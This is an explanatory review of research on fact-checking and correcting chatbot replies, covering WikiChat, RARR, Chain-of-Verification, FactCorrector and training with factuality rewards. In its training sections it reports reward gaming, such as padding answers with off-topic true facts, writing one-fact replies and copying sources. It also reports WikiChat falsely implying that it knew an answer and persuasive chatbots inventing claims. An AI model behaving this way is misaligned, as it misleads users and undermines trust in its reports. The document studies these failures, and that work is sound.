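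Two other versions help to separate these effects. Qwen3-8B scored 74.34 when the feedback contained only fluency scores for the facts, the same as for the whole reply, and 79.42 when it contained only factual verdicts. Splitting the reply therefore helped the model only when the facts came with verdicts. The fluency scores contributed little in any test. In five of six cases, the version with only factual verdicts had a slightly higher dialogue fact score than the full method, and naturalness differed by at most 0.06.

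### What the comparison leaves out

Fine-Refine also scored higher than G-Retriever, from the knowledge-graph experiments, and Self-RAG, which trains a model to decide when to search and to judge whether the evidence supports its reply. Both systems retrieve information before or while writing, and both ran on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Without any retrieval or correction, the newer Llama-3.1-8B matched Self-RAG on HybriDialogue (both scored 79.74) and beat it on OpenDialKG (85.00 against 84.06). Fine-Refine's use of newer models could therefore account for much of its lead over these systems.

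A better test would give Llama-3.1-8B the Wikipedia passages before it writes its reply, then measure how much Fine-Refine improves that reply. Without that test, the results don't show that correcting facts afterwards is better than retrieving good evidence beforehand, which takes far fewer calls to the model.

Human raters also did not compare the accuracy of the replies before and after correction. Fine-Refine and the automatic score both rely on Wikipedia, although the largest gain at least came from a Qwen model rather than from the Llama family, which produces the score's verdicts.

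Finally, models with seven or eight billion parameters are far weaker than those behind leading chatbots in late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and Hu and colleagues found that splitting tends to help them less. *Factored Verification* (2023) reports a similar pattern in detecting hallucinations in summaries. Checking each claim separately gave ChatGPT an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 61.2% when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary. With GPT-4, the difference was much smaller, at 76.2% compared with 75.5%.

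### Earlier methods that checked one point at a time

Two important forerunners of Fine-Refine show more clearly why it can help to examine each fact separately. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) had Google's PaLM model write questions about every part of a text, then searched the web for each question. PaLM compared the text with the evidence and edited it only where the two disagreed. In one of the examples that taught PaLM the task, a text says that the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. An article gives the interval as two hours, so the edit changes only the number.

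The researchers measured two things: how many sentences the evidence fully supported, and how well the edit preserved the original. They needed both because an editor could get perfect support by replacing the reply with a copy of the evidence. Preservation was

P = I × max(1 − d / n, 0)

Here I is 1 if people judged that the edit completely kept the original intent and 0 if not, d is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and n is the length of the original.

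One test used 150 answers that LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model, gave to questions asked in conversation. RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 13.2% to 28.3% and kept the original intent in 95.6% of cases. EFEC, an earlier editor that used all the evidence at once, raised support to 48.7% but kept the intent in only 39.7%. EFEC often condensed a passage into one sentence, which is easier to support than several. Gao and colleagues note that preserving the original may matter less in dialogue, because a question often has many acceptable answers.

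In this test, an automatic support score improved substantially only when the system searched for one point at a time. The score rose from 18.8 to 29.4 with a separate search for each question, but only from 19.7 to 20.6 with the whole reply as a single search. One search per sentence did no better than the whole reply. Separate questions may have helped partly because PaLM could use the conversation to write questions that made sense on their own.

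RARR also shows a weakness of correcting facts separately. One text said that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR correctly changed five fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged, so the corrected text contradicted itself. A model that rewrites the whole reply could correct the conclusion too. Fine-Refine rewrites the whole reply after checking the facts, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it fixes conclusions that depend on a corrected fact.

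The second forerunner used no outside source. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write a draft, ask itself questions about the draft, answer them and revise. This can work because models often answer a short question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer answer. For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born. In a test with similar lists, about 17% of Llama 65B's entries were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly.

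The researchers tested several versions on biographies. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered its questions in a single pass, with the draft in its context. In the factored version, it answered each question separately without the draft in its context, so it couldn't copy mistakes from it. A third version also explicitly compared each answer with the draft.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography |
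|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Going by these averages, the best version cut unsupported facts per biography from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. All three versions checked individual claims, so these differences show the value of independent checks more than the value of splitting. Fine-Refine's checker isn't independent in this way, because it judges a statement that the same model has just written. It uses Wikipedia passages instead, which Dhuliawala and colleagues expected would improve their method too.

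### Tests outside dialogue

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback on whole sentences with feedback on single facts. GPT-4o used only its own knowledge to correct biographies that GPT-3 had written. When it wasn't told what was wrong, 23% of the sentences in the corrected text were factual. This rose to 25% with a list of suspect sentences and to 31% with a list of suspect facts. The paper reports these as relative gains of 10.6% and 35.5%, which sound larger than they are, since 64% of the sentences were still wrong even with the list of facts.

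The list of flagged sentences and the list of flagged facts also came from different methods. Both methods compare a text with other drafts by a model and flag whatever the drafts don't agree on, but the fact-level method was better at finding wrong facts, so its list may have been more accurate as well as more specific. GPT-4o also judged its own corrections, although it had the real Wikipedia biographies to compare them with.

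Feedback without details has had mixed results. In *HalluScope* (2026), telling a model that handles images and text that its answer might be wrong raised its hallucination score from 54.2 to 64.4. But marking the wrong words and naming the type of error improved accuracy. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), however, having models review their own code reduced references to invented software packages by two to three percentage points.

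Two studies of more formal tasks suggest that a reliable check brings most of the benefit, even if it doesn't locate the error. *GraphInstruct* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to build networks that met given conditions. Telling the model only whether it had passed or failed produced 75% of the total gain, and details about the failed conditions produced the rest. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), a single verdict on a whole database query worked well, and pointing to the faulty part consistently improved results further. Programs can check such tasks far more reliably than a language model can check a chat reply, so the proportions may differ in dialogue.

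One recent comparison found no clear advantage for claim-level checking. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) built a system that assesses research hypotheses and ties each supported claim to a quotation from a paper. Its hallucination rate was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for a version of Self-Refine, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.61). With only 40 hypotheses, the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 points in Self-Refine's favour to about 20 points in Eze's, so the test can't show that the two methods are equally good either.

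### Rewriting everything with good evidence

The strongest competitor to fact-level correction is simply to retrieve text about the user's question and have a model rewrite the whole answer from it. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) compares this approach with its own method, which splits an answer into facts and links each one to every passage that supports or contradicts it. The method then gives the rewriting model the false facts along with the passages that contradict them, which Fine-Refine doesn't do. The paper also tests RAC, an earlier method that corrects each fact using only the documents retrieved for it.

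The table shows the percentage of supported facts in 200 answers to questions from Reddit. About half of the answers in the full collection came from a language model that the researchers had told to make mistakes.

| Model | Before | FactCorrector | RAC | Whole answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 70 | 93 | 86 | 91 |
| Granite-4.0-small | 74 | 93 | 88 | 86 |
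| GPT-OSS-120B | 62 | 84 | 85 | 79 |

FactCorrector beat whole-answer rewriting by one to seven points, but RAC did worse than whole-answer rewriting with two of the four models. On ChatGPT biographies, whole-answer rewriting also beat FactCorrector with two models, narrowly with Llama and more clearly with GPT-OSS. Correcting facts one by one therefore did not always give a better result.

FactCorrector had another advantage in these tests because it keeps a rewrite only if its own factuality score goes up, and the researchers measured the results with the same scoring method and language model. Its score could therefore hardly fall, while the other methods had no such safeguard. This may explain the results on history questions, where about 89% of the facts in the answers were supported from the start. FactCorrector changed almost nothing there, while rewriting whole answers made the results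 slightly worse with three of the four models.

Fact-level correction had a much clearer lead in leaving correct statements alone. The researchers gave each method 100 claims that they assumed to be true, and asked another model whether the "corrected" version still meant the same. Depending on the model that did the correcting, FactCorrector preserved the meaning in 60% to 87% of cases and RAC in 73% to 87%, but whole-answer rewriting did so in only 6% to 13%. Some of those rewrites may still have been true, for instance if they changed the meaning by adding details.

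However, fact-level correction also loses correct facts. In a small study of 30 corrected answers, people found that FactCorrector had fixed 67.4% of the wrong facts but lost 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers contained more correct facts than wrong ones, so the average correction fixed about 1.6 wrong facts and lost about 1.2 correct ones.

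## How much does fact checking add inside a complete chatbot?

WikiChat, a chatbot that Stanford University researchers built in 2023, drafts a reply, keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports, adds other material from Wikipedia, and writes a new reply from the combined list. FactCorrector instead repairs the draft. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wikipedia supported 97.3% of the chatbot's claims, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4 could not search Wikipedia in that test, so the 31-point difference combines the effects of searching and checking.

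### How WikiChat builds a reply

The same language model carries out all seven stages, with a different prompt for each:

1. The model writes a search query and notes whether the answer should be recent, from a particular year or from any time. The search returns three Wikipedia passages.
2. The model turns the relevant parts of those passages into bullet points and discards the rest.
3. Separately, and without seeing the passages, the model drafts a reply to the user.
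4. It splits the draft into claims that make sense alone, and the system retrieves two passages for each claim.
5. It reasons step by step about each claim and gives one of the three usual verdicts. Only supported claims survive.
6. It writes a new reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
7. It scores that reply for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct treatment of time, and then revises it.

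Stage 3 includes a draft because some questions have no passage that answers them. When a user asked whether Apple would remain a big player in technology, GPT-4 combined the company's market value, loyal customers and work on new products. All of that would be hard to find in one place with a search, but the system can check each point once the model has made it.

Stages 4 and 5 handle dates carefully. The checking prompt includes a worked example with the claim that the last eruption of Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, started on March 25, 1984. One passage describes an eruption that began that day, which on its own would seem to support the claim, but another mentions an eruption in November 2022, so the right verdict is "refuted".

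The researchers first tried a specialised checker trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset made from edited Wikipedia sentences. The checker did poorly on chatbot claims and couldn't use the conversation as context.

### How accurate were the replies?

To test WikiChat, Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4 play a curious user who knew only the title and first sentence of a Wikipedia article. Each chatbot held 60 conversations and gave five replies in each. Twenty topics were popular, such as Barack Obama, and twenty were obscure, with fewer than 1,000 page views. The other twenty were recent, from the first four months of 2023, after the models' training data ended.

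GPT-4 split all the chatbots' replies into 5,974 claims. Three crowd workers judged each claim against five passages, and the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia when the workers found too little information. The table shows the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported. Unverifiable claims count as failures, so these scores are stricter than the dialogue fact score.

| Chatbot | Popular | Obscure | Recent | All |
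|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 94.9 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 66.1 |
| WikiChat with GPT-3.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 91.9 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| WikiChat with a trained LLaMA | 95.2 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| LLaMA alone | 83.9 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 40.9 |
| Atlas | 90.6 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 |

With GPT-4, the gain was 3.9 points on popular topics, 38.6 on obscure ones and 51.0 on recent ones. The overall gain therefore depends on the mix of topics. If nine in ten conversations had been about popular topics, with the rest split evenly between obscure and recent ones, the overall gain would have been about eight points.

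WikiChat got its high score while making more claims than GPT-4, an average of 3.6 per reply compared with 2.5. Going by these averages, WikiChat made about one unsupported claim in every ten replies, while GPT-4 made nearly one per reply. When GPT-4 rated the style of the conversations on five-point scales, the two chatbots scored within 0.2 points of each other. These ratings are rough, especially for naturalness, where GPT-4's agreement with one researcher had a kappa of only 0.11.

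In a second test, 40 people each chatted with either WikiChat or GPT-4 about a recent topic of their choice, without knowing which chatbot they had. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. Users rated WikiChat 3.8 out of 5 on average and GPT-4 3.4, a much smaller difference than in accuracy.

Part of the reason is that users often didn't notice the errors. One person asked GPT-4 about *Reality*, a 2023 film about a whistleblower. GPT-4 invented a thriller set in a virtual reality game, with a cast that included Tom Holland and Rami Malek. The user replied, "Oh cool, I love Tom Holland and Rami Malek."

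### Did the gain come from searching or from checking?

Atlas, an earlier model with three billion parameters, gives some idea of what retrieval can do alone, because it writes its replies from retrieved passages and has no separate step for checking claims. Semnani and colleagues gave it the same copy of Wikipedia as WikiChat. Wikipedia supported 88.8% of Atlas's claims, almost 23 percentage points more than for GPT-4, a far more capable model. WikiChat with GPT-3.5 was barely ahead of Atlas overall and slightly behind it on obscure and recent topics.

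But Atlas made only 1.4 claims per reply on average. When the simulated user asked about the men's singles final at the 2023 Australian Open, Atlas replied only that it took place in Melbourne, while WikiChat named the players and gave the score. GPT-4's reply described an exciting match in which "Player A" beat "Player B". Atlas also differs from WikiChat in its language model and training, so the 8.5-point gap between Atlas and the best version of WikiChat doesn't measure the effect of fact checking.

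The paper's appendix gives a closer look at what the check contributed. For the average reply, the GPT-4 version had 4.0 bullet points from the search and 2.4 claims from the draft. Of the draft claims, 61.7% passed the check, so the draft's share of the material for the new reply was

(2.4 × 0.617) / (4.0 + 2.4 × 0.617) = 27%

Semnani and colleagues report that 27.0% of the claims in the final replies came from checked drafts. The formula produces the same figure, so 27.0% seems to describe what went into the last two stages, not what came out. About 5.5 items went in and only 3.6 claims came out, so the true share of the final claims could be higher or lower.

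The same numbers give a rough estimate of what would happen without the check, if we assume that the verdicts were right and that Wikipedia supported every bullet point from the search. If all 2.4 draft claims had gone in unchecked, about 86% of the material would have been supported instead of 100%. Leaving out the draft would also have avoided this loss, without any check. On this estimate, the check's main benefit was to let the chatbot use the model's own knowledge without adding unsupported claims. This added about 1.5 claims to the 4.0 from the search, though some may have repeated what the search had already found.

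The check also seems to have rejected many good claims. On popular topics, it rejected 19.9% of the claims in GPT-4's drafts. When GPT-4 chatted alone about the same topics with the same prompt, people found only 5.1% of its claims unsupported. The conversations weren't identical, but if the drafts had a similar share of unsupported claims, Wikipedia supports roughly three-quarters of the rejected claims. The check looked at only two passages per claim, which may explain some of these mistakes.

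With GPT-3.5, fact checking also accepted some claims it should have rejected. On obscure topics, the check accepted 57.7% of the draft claims, although people found only 50.0% of GPT-3.5's claims supported when it chatted alone. This version of WikiChat also had its lowest score, 82.2%, on these topics.

A direct test would give one model the same passages and compare its replies with and without the check. Neither the 2023 paper nor a follow-up by the same group, *SPAGHETTI* (Zhang, Semnani and colleagues, 2024), includes this test. *SPAGHETTI* describes a question-answering system that also uses checked claims from a draft. The system answered 92 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 81 for GPT-4 alone. The researchers measured what text, tables and Wikidata each contributed, but not what the check contributed.

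The software now makes the missing comparison fairly easy. Users can run the full system, a version that only retrieves and writes, or one that only drafts and corrects, according to the project's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *WikiChat*. The instructions don't include accuracy figures for any of them.

The closest available test comes from question answering. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that also combines a draft with selected evidence and checks the statements from both. Removing the draft or the evidence made the answers substantially less correct, but removing the check made almost no difference to correctness. This fits the estimate that most of WikiChat's useful content came from stages other than fact checking. The researchers behind VeriCite still consider the check critical for reliable citations. A correctness score based on whether the expected answer appears can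 also miss false statements added alongside it, which a check is meant to remove.

It is also uncertain how much a checker relies on the evidence it receives. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that models can give the same verdict after the supporting evidence is removed, partly because they rely on what they learned in training. This is a particular risk in WikiChat because the same model writes the draft and checks it.

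### What if Wikipedia has no answer?

When the search finds nothing relevant and no claim from the draft passes the check, WikiChat skips stage 6 and sends "Sorry, I'm not sure" to stage 7, which rewrites it to suit the conversation. This happened in 12.7% of the GPT-4 version's replies. The rate was 1.1% on popular topics, 19.0% on obscure ones and 18.0% on recent ones.

The rewriting can turn an honest answer into an evasive one. A user asked which ethical dilemmas the characters face in *M3GAN*, a film about an artificial intelligence. WikiChat had found nothing, but it replied that the film raises ethical questions about AI and that it didn't want to spoil the plot, which falsely suggests that it knew the answer. WikiChat couldn't catch the problem because it doesn't check its final wording.

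In the user study, six people complained that WikiChat hadn't answered some of their questions directly. The researchers found that Wikipedia lacked the information. If the replies had made this clear, these users would at least have known to look elsewhere.

A chatbot is more likely to fill gaps with made-up claims when it has a goal. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) used WikiChat's method in chatbots that encouraged people to give to charity, visit Japan or look after their health. With Llama 3 and simulated users who were hard to persuade, the method produced a smaller share of supported claims than the unaided model on two of the three tasks (66.8% against 80.5% for travel, and 76.7% against 85.1% for health). The researchers explain that the fact check left the model with too few facts, so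 it made up new claims to stay persuasive.

When a draft contains a false statement, their own chatbot, PersuaBot, looks for a true one that serves the same purpose. In one draft, the model invented a girl called Maria whom the charity Save the Children had helped out of poverty. Searching for "Maria" would have been useless, so PersuaBot searched for an inspiring story about a child the charity had helped. It found one about two sisters in Yemen, Maha and Maya, who had recovered after a landmine injured them.

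Furumai and colleagues also had 160 people chat about donating with four chatbots built on GPT-3.5. People found support for 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims, 88.8% of those made with WikiChat's method, and 76.1% of those from GPT-3.5 alone. There were only about 116 claims per chatbot, so the gap between PersuaBot and WikiChat could be chance. WikiChat's lead over GPT-3.5 alone is less likely to be chance, but the unaided model again had no search, which could explain part of the lead.

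### What did it cost?

WikiChat with GPT-4 took 26.6 seconds per reply, compared with 5.8 seconds for GPT-4 alone, even though WikiChat ran some stages in parallel. Searching Wikipedia took about 0.2 seconds, and the model calls took nearly all the rest. Five people in the user study complained about the wait.

The complete chatbot cost 19.6 cents per claim, compared with 0.7 cents for GPT-4. At the average number of claims, a reply cost about 71 cents, compared with less than two cents for GPT-4. The chatbot's figures include every stage, so they don't show the cost of fact checking alone.

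To make WikiChat faster, Semnani and colleagues recorded 37,499 inputs and outputs from the GPT-4 version and used most of them to train a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate it, a method called distillation. The small model gave verdicts without writing out its reasoning, and it combined the last two stages. A reply took 7.6 seconds, and Wikipedia supported 91.1% of its claims, slightly more than for WikiChat with GPT-3.5. These changes removed much of the delay, but accuracy was about six points lower than with GPT-4.

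Later versions of WikiChat also made fewer calls. Version 2.0, from August 2024, let the model draft a reply and list its claims in one step. According to SourceForge's *WikiChat 2.1* (2025), the next version always combines these tasks, adds citations to the reply and covers 25 languages. The notes for these versions don't report new accuracy tests, so the 97.3% applies only to the 2023 system.

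Checking each claim separately still takes many model calls and searches for long texts. In *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE needed an average of 125 model calls and 94 searches per text, and VeriScore needed 45 calls and 34 searches. A chatbot's replies are usually much shorter, but the user has to wait while they are checked.

A faster option is to compare the reply with passages the chatbot has already retrieved. vLLM (2025), which develops software for running language models, describes a detector called HaluGate that marks unsupported words directly. It takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of source text and about 365 milliseconds with 16,000. HaluGate is far quicker than a series of model calls, but it can't find evidence that the first search missed.

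HaluGate also saves time by deciding from the user's message whether the reply needs checking. It would check the answer to "When was Einstein born?" but not a poem about autumn or an opinion. This is riskier in conversation, where a single reply often mixes facts and opinions.

### What do current products check?

GPT-4 without a search engine is no longer a realistic comparison, because leading chatbots can now search the web. A fact check now has to improve on a reply that already draws on retrieved pages, which leaves less room for gains like WikiChat's. It also has to deal with worse sources than Wikipedia. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that Qwen Chat generally avoided non-credible sources, but when a reply did cite one, around 60% of its factual statements relied on such sources.

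Cloud companies sell checks that developers can add to their own chatbots. Several are fast enough for live use, but they often assess units larger than a single fact. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the service responds in less than half a second and treats each sentence as one claim. In Google's example, the first sentence of a reply is that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, and the second is that it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The service gives a citation for the first sentence but not the second, although Winslet did star in the film, and scores the whole reply 0.54 out of 1. A chatbot that deleted unsupported sentences would remove the correct claim about Winslet along with the false one about Pitt.

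*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that scores each reply as a whole. The reply gets one score for agreement with the source and another for relevance to the question. If the developer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the service blocks any reply that scores lower on either one. The default version doesn't support conversational uses, and it gives lower scores to reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so chatbot developers have to select the newer version.

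Two other companies describe finer checks. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* flags factual claims that the developer's documents contradict or don't support, and ignores opinions and questions. In 2024, Microsoft announced a feature that marks the unsupported parts of a reply and can rewrite them in real time. However, Microsoft recommends in its documentation that live systems use a simpler mode that only reports whether the text is grounded. It suggests using the mode with explanations during development.

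The services from Google, AWS and OpenAI all compare replies with documents that the developer supplies. This suits a chatbot that answers questions about a bank's fees, but the developer has to keep the documents correct and up to date. Google and AWS don't publish error rates alongside their instructions for these services. AWS advises developers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching between the two versions of its service, because the same reply can get a different score in each.

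## Can fact checks train a chatbot to hallucinate less?

Checking a reply before sending it adds delay and expense to every message. Developers can instead run the checks during training, so that the model learns to make fewer unsupported statements and users don't have to wait. But the model also learns from the checker's mistakes.

### Learning from pairs of replies

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had Llama-1, a small open model, write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They used FActScore to measure the share of supported facts in each biography, then paired biographies of the same person and treated the one with the larger share as better. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, so this produced up to 13,320 training examples without human labelling.

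They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For a reply y, let

g(y) = log p_new(y) − log p_old(y)

This measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [g(better) − g(worse)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Both values of g start at 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the gap between the two replies widens.

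On 59 new people, the method raised Llama-2's correct facts per biography from 12.2 to 17.1 and reduced its incorrect ones from 5.2 to 2.0, compared with a version trained only to imitate the sample biographies. Because FActScore supplied both the training signal and these results, the researchers also had people check biographies from the Llama-1 version. Accuracy rose from 58% to 85% by the human count and from 67% to 92% by FActScore. The human check therefore confirmed the improvement, but it also showed that FActScore overestimated the accuracy of both versions.

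The gain was smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained as a chatbot: its accuracy on biographies rose from 74.8% to 83.1%. GPT-4 judged the Llama-1 trained on facts less conversational than the version trained only by imitation on 77.5% of 40 questions.

DPO treats each reply as a unit, so it also makes any false sentences in the better reply more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) introduced a version that learns only from the correct sentences in the better reply and the incorrect ones in the worse reply.

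### Rewarding each reply directly

Tian and colleagues collected their replies once, before training. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new replies as it improves and receives a numerical reward for each. Training aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × distance from the original model

For each question, the system samples several replies and calculates

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

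Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A common version, GRPO, also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group.

If the reward is the share of supported facts, one safe fact scores higher than a detailed answer with a single mistake. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to game a reward. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the paper's model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

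Their reward has three parts:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μR

S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of verifiable claims, both counted with VeriScore. R is 1 if a language model rates the reply above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

The table applies this to three invented replies, assuming that only the detailed answer beats the reference reply. The last column shows an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if the evidence contradicts nothing in the reply. This column also assumes that the evidence contradicts the unsupported facts.

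| Reply | Supported facts | S / T | S / (T + 1) | With relevance (μ = 0.1) | With relevance and detail (both 0.1) | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Detailed answer | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Mostly off-topic facts | 29 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.28 | 0 |

Adding 1 to the denominator stops the one-fact reply from scoring highest. The relevance term then ranks the detailed answer first, but a large reward for detail ranks the off-topic reply first again.

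Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 artificial questions and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
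| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and a little detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Share, relevance and more detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest supported share also produced the answers GPT-4o rated lowest. The researchers chose a reward for their main model that combined supported share and relevance but omitted the detail term.

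They also trained a model with DPO. It reached almost the same supported share (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%. They chose the DPO pairs by supported share and length, without considering relevance, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the better method.

VeriScore was also too slow at first, taking about two minutes per answer. The researchers reduced this to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but the checks alone occupied 32 high-end graphics processors. No humans checked the final answers, so the accuracy results depend on VeriScore, although the researchers ran it with different models in training and testing.

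### Is one verdict per reply enough?

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested the all-or-nothing reward. Their checker reads the whole reply alongside eight retrieved passages and looks for contradictions, without splitting the reply into separate facts. This let the system process two to four times as many replies as a VeriScore reward did. If this works as well as grading each fact, developers could avoid much of the computation that fact-level training requires.

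The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with each reward and measured the share of wrong claims in long answers. They also used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of answers to general requests.

| Model and reward | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Graded by VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.2% | 41.7 |
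| Graded by VeriScore | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.7% | 43.0 |

Training with the all-or-nothing reward cut the larger model's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The model therefore did not simply learn to leave everything out.

In the invented example, the all-or-nothing reward favours the one-fact reply. Similarly, in training, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak. Tripling the penalty prevented this, so the answers stayed detailed in large part because of the penalty.

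The comparison with graded rewards is also indirect, because the all-or-nothing and graded rewards differ in whether the checker splits the reply and whether it penalises claims that are unsupported but not contradicted. The description of the graded reward also doesn't mention a relevance term, which had prevented a similar loss of quality in Meta's experiments. The researchers tried a 0–10 rating of the whole reply and a pass mark of 0.5 for VeriScore, and both led to problems with answer quality. These tests suggest that neither judging the whole reply nor using two possible rewards is enough by itself, but they don't show how the all-or-nothing reward compares with a graded reward that includes relevance.

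Later results are less favourable to both kinds of reward. *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with each reward and used a score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. Averaged over five benchmarks, the scores for the two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other on every model. Both rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 61.5 to about 68, but neither made much difference to Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. Part of the disagreement with earlier results may come from the measure, since a model that only drops wrong claims improves less on this score than on an error rate.

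Their own method did better. They trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on biographies from 39.9 to 49.7. Giving the original model retrieved evidence instead raised the score to 84.4, and combining the two gave 86.5. When a model lacks the facts, as it often does with biographies, retrieval helps much more than training it to be careful.

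Answers lost more detail under a stricter, all-or-nothing reward. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an answer a reward of 1 only if every factual sentence had support, so an unsupported sentence could lose the reward even if no evidence contradicted it. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%. But the average number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and the share of points covered on a checklist written for each question fell from 36.4% to 16.3%.

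Wang and colleagues responded by rewarding the checklist directly:

reward = 0.5 × full support + 0.4 × checklist coverage + 0.1 × relevance

With this reward, 38.2% of the answers were fully supported and coverage rose to 46.1%. Unlike a count of supported claims, a checklist gives no credit for correct facts about immigration law when the user asked about a person. But someone has to decide in advance what a good answer should contain, and in this case several language models did so.

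A model that is given source passages can also earn a high reward by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward gaming and cites earlier evidence that readers find heavily copied answers less useful.

### Do the gains survive an independent test?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Meta's, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and compared the results on the same questions. With Meta's reward, the share of supported claims in biographies was 34.2%, compared with 35.1% for the original model. The method's only significant gain was 0.017 on a combined score from 0 to 1, after the researchers removed irrelevant claims.

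This is weak evidence against Meta's result, because Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth of the original training steps and trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. The five methods they tested also did not include the all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues. Still, the test suggests that a modest training budget may not produce a noticeable improvement.

FAITH, another of the five methods, produced something like the one-fact reply in practice. Its biographies contained an average of 0.6 claims, yet it had the highest share of supported claims of all the models, at 37.4%. Irrelevant facts also appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Meta's reward, but the share was similar or larger for the other methods that produced long answers, so Meta's reward may not have caused them.

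The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of training method. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of statements that were supported fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. A model trained with one source could therefore learn to avoid true statements that only another source confirms.

### What do leading laboratories report?

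Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, reports using fact-level rewards to train a large medical model. According to *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the company's previous model was trained with checklists of good medical practice. Once that model met the common criteria, it increased its reward by adding rarer clinical details, which raised the risk of hallucination. The company therefore added a fact-level checker that searches medical sources.

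One round of training can produce thousands of facts to check, so the system stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for facts with similar meanings. This eliminated about 85% of the searches. But the system can wrongly reuse a verdict when two statements differ only in the dose of a drug, so the developers had to add a step to reduce the effect of these errors.

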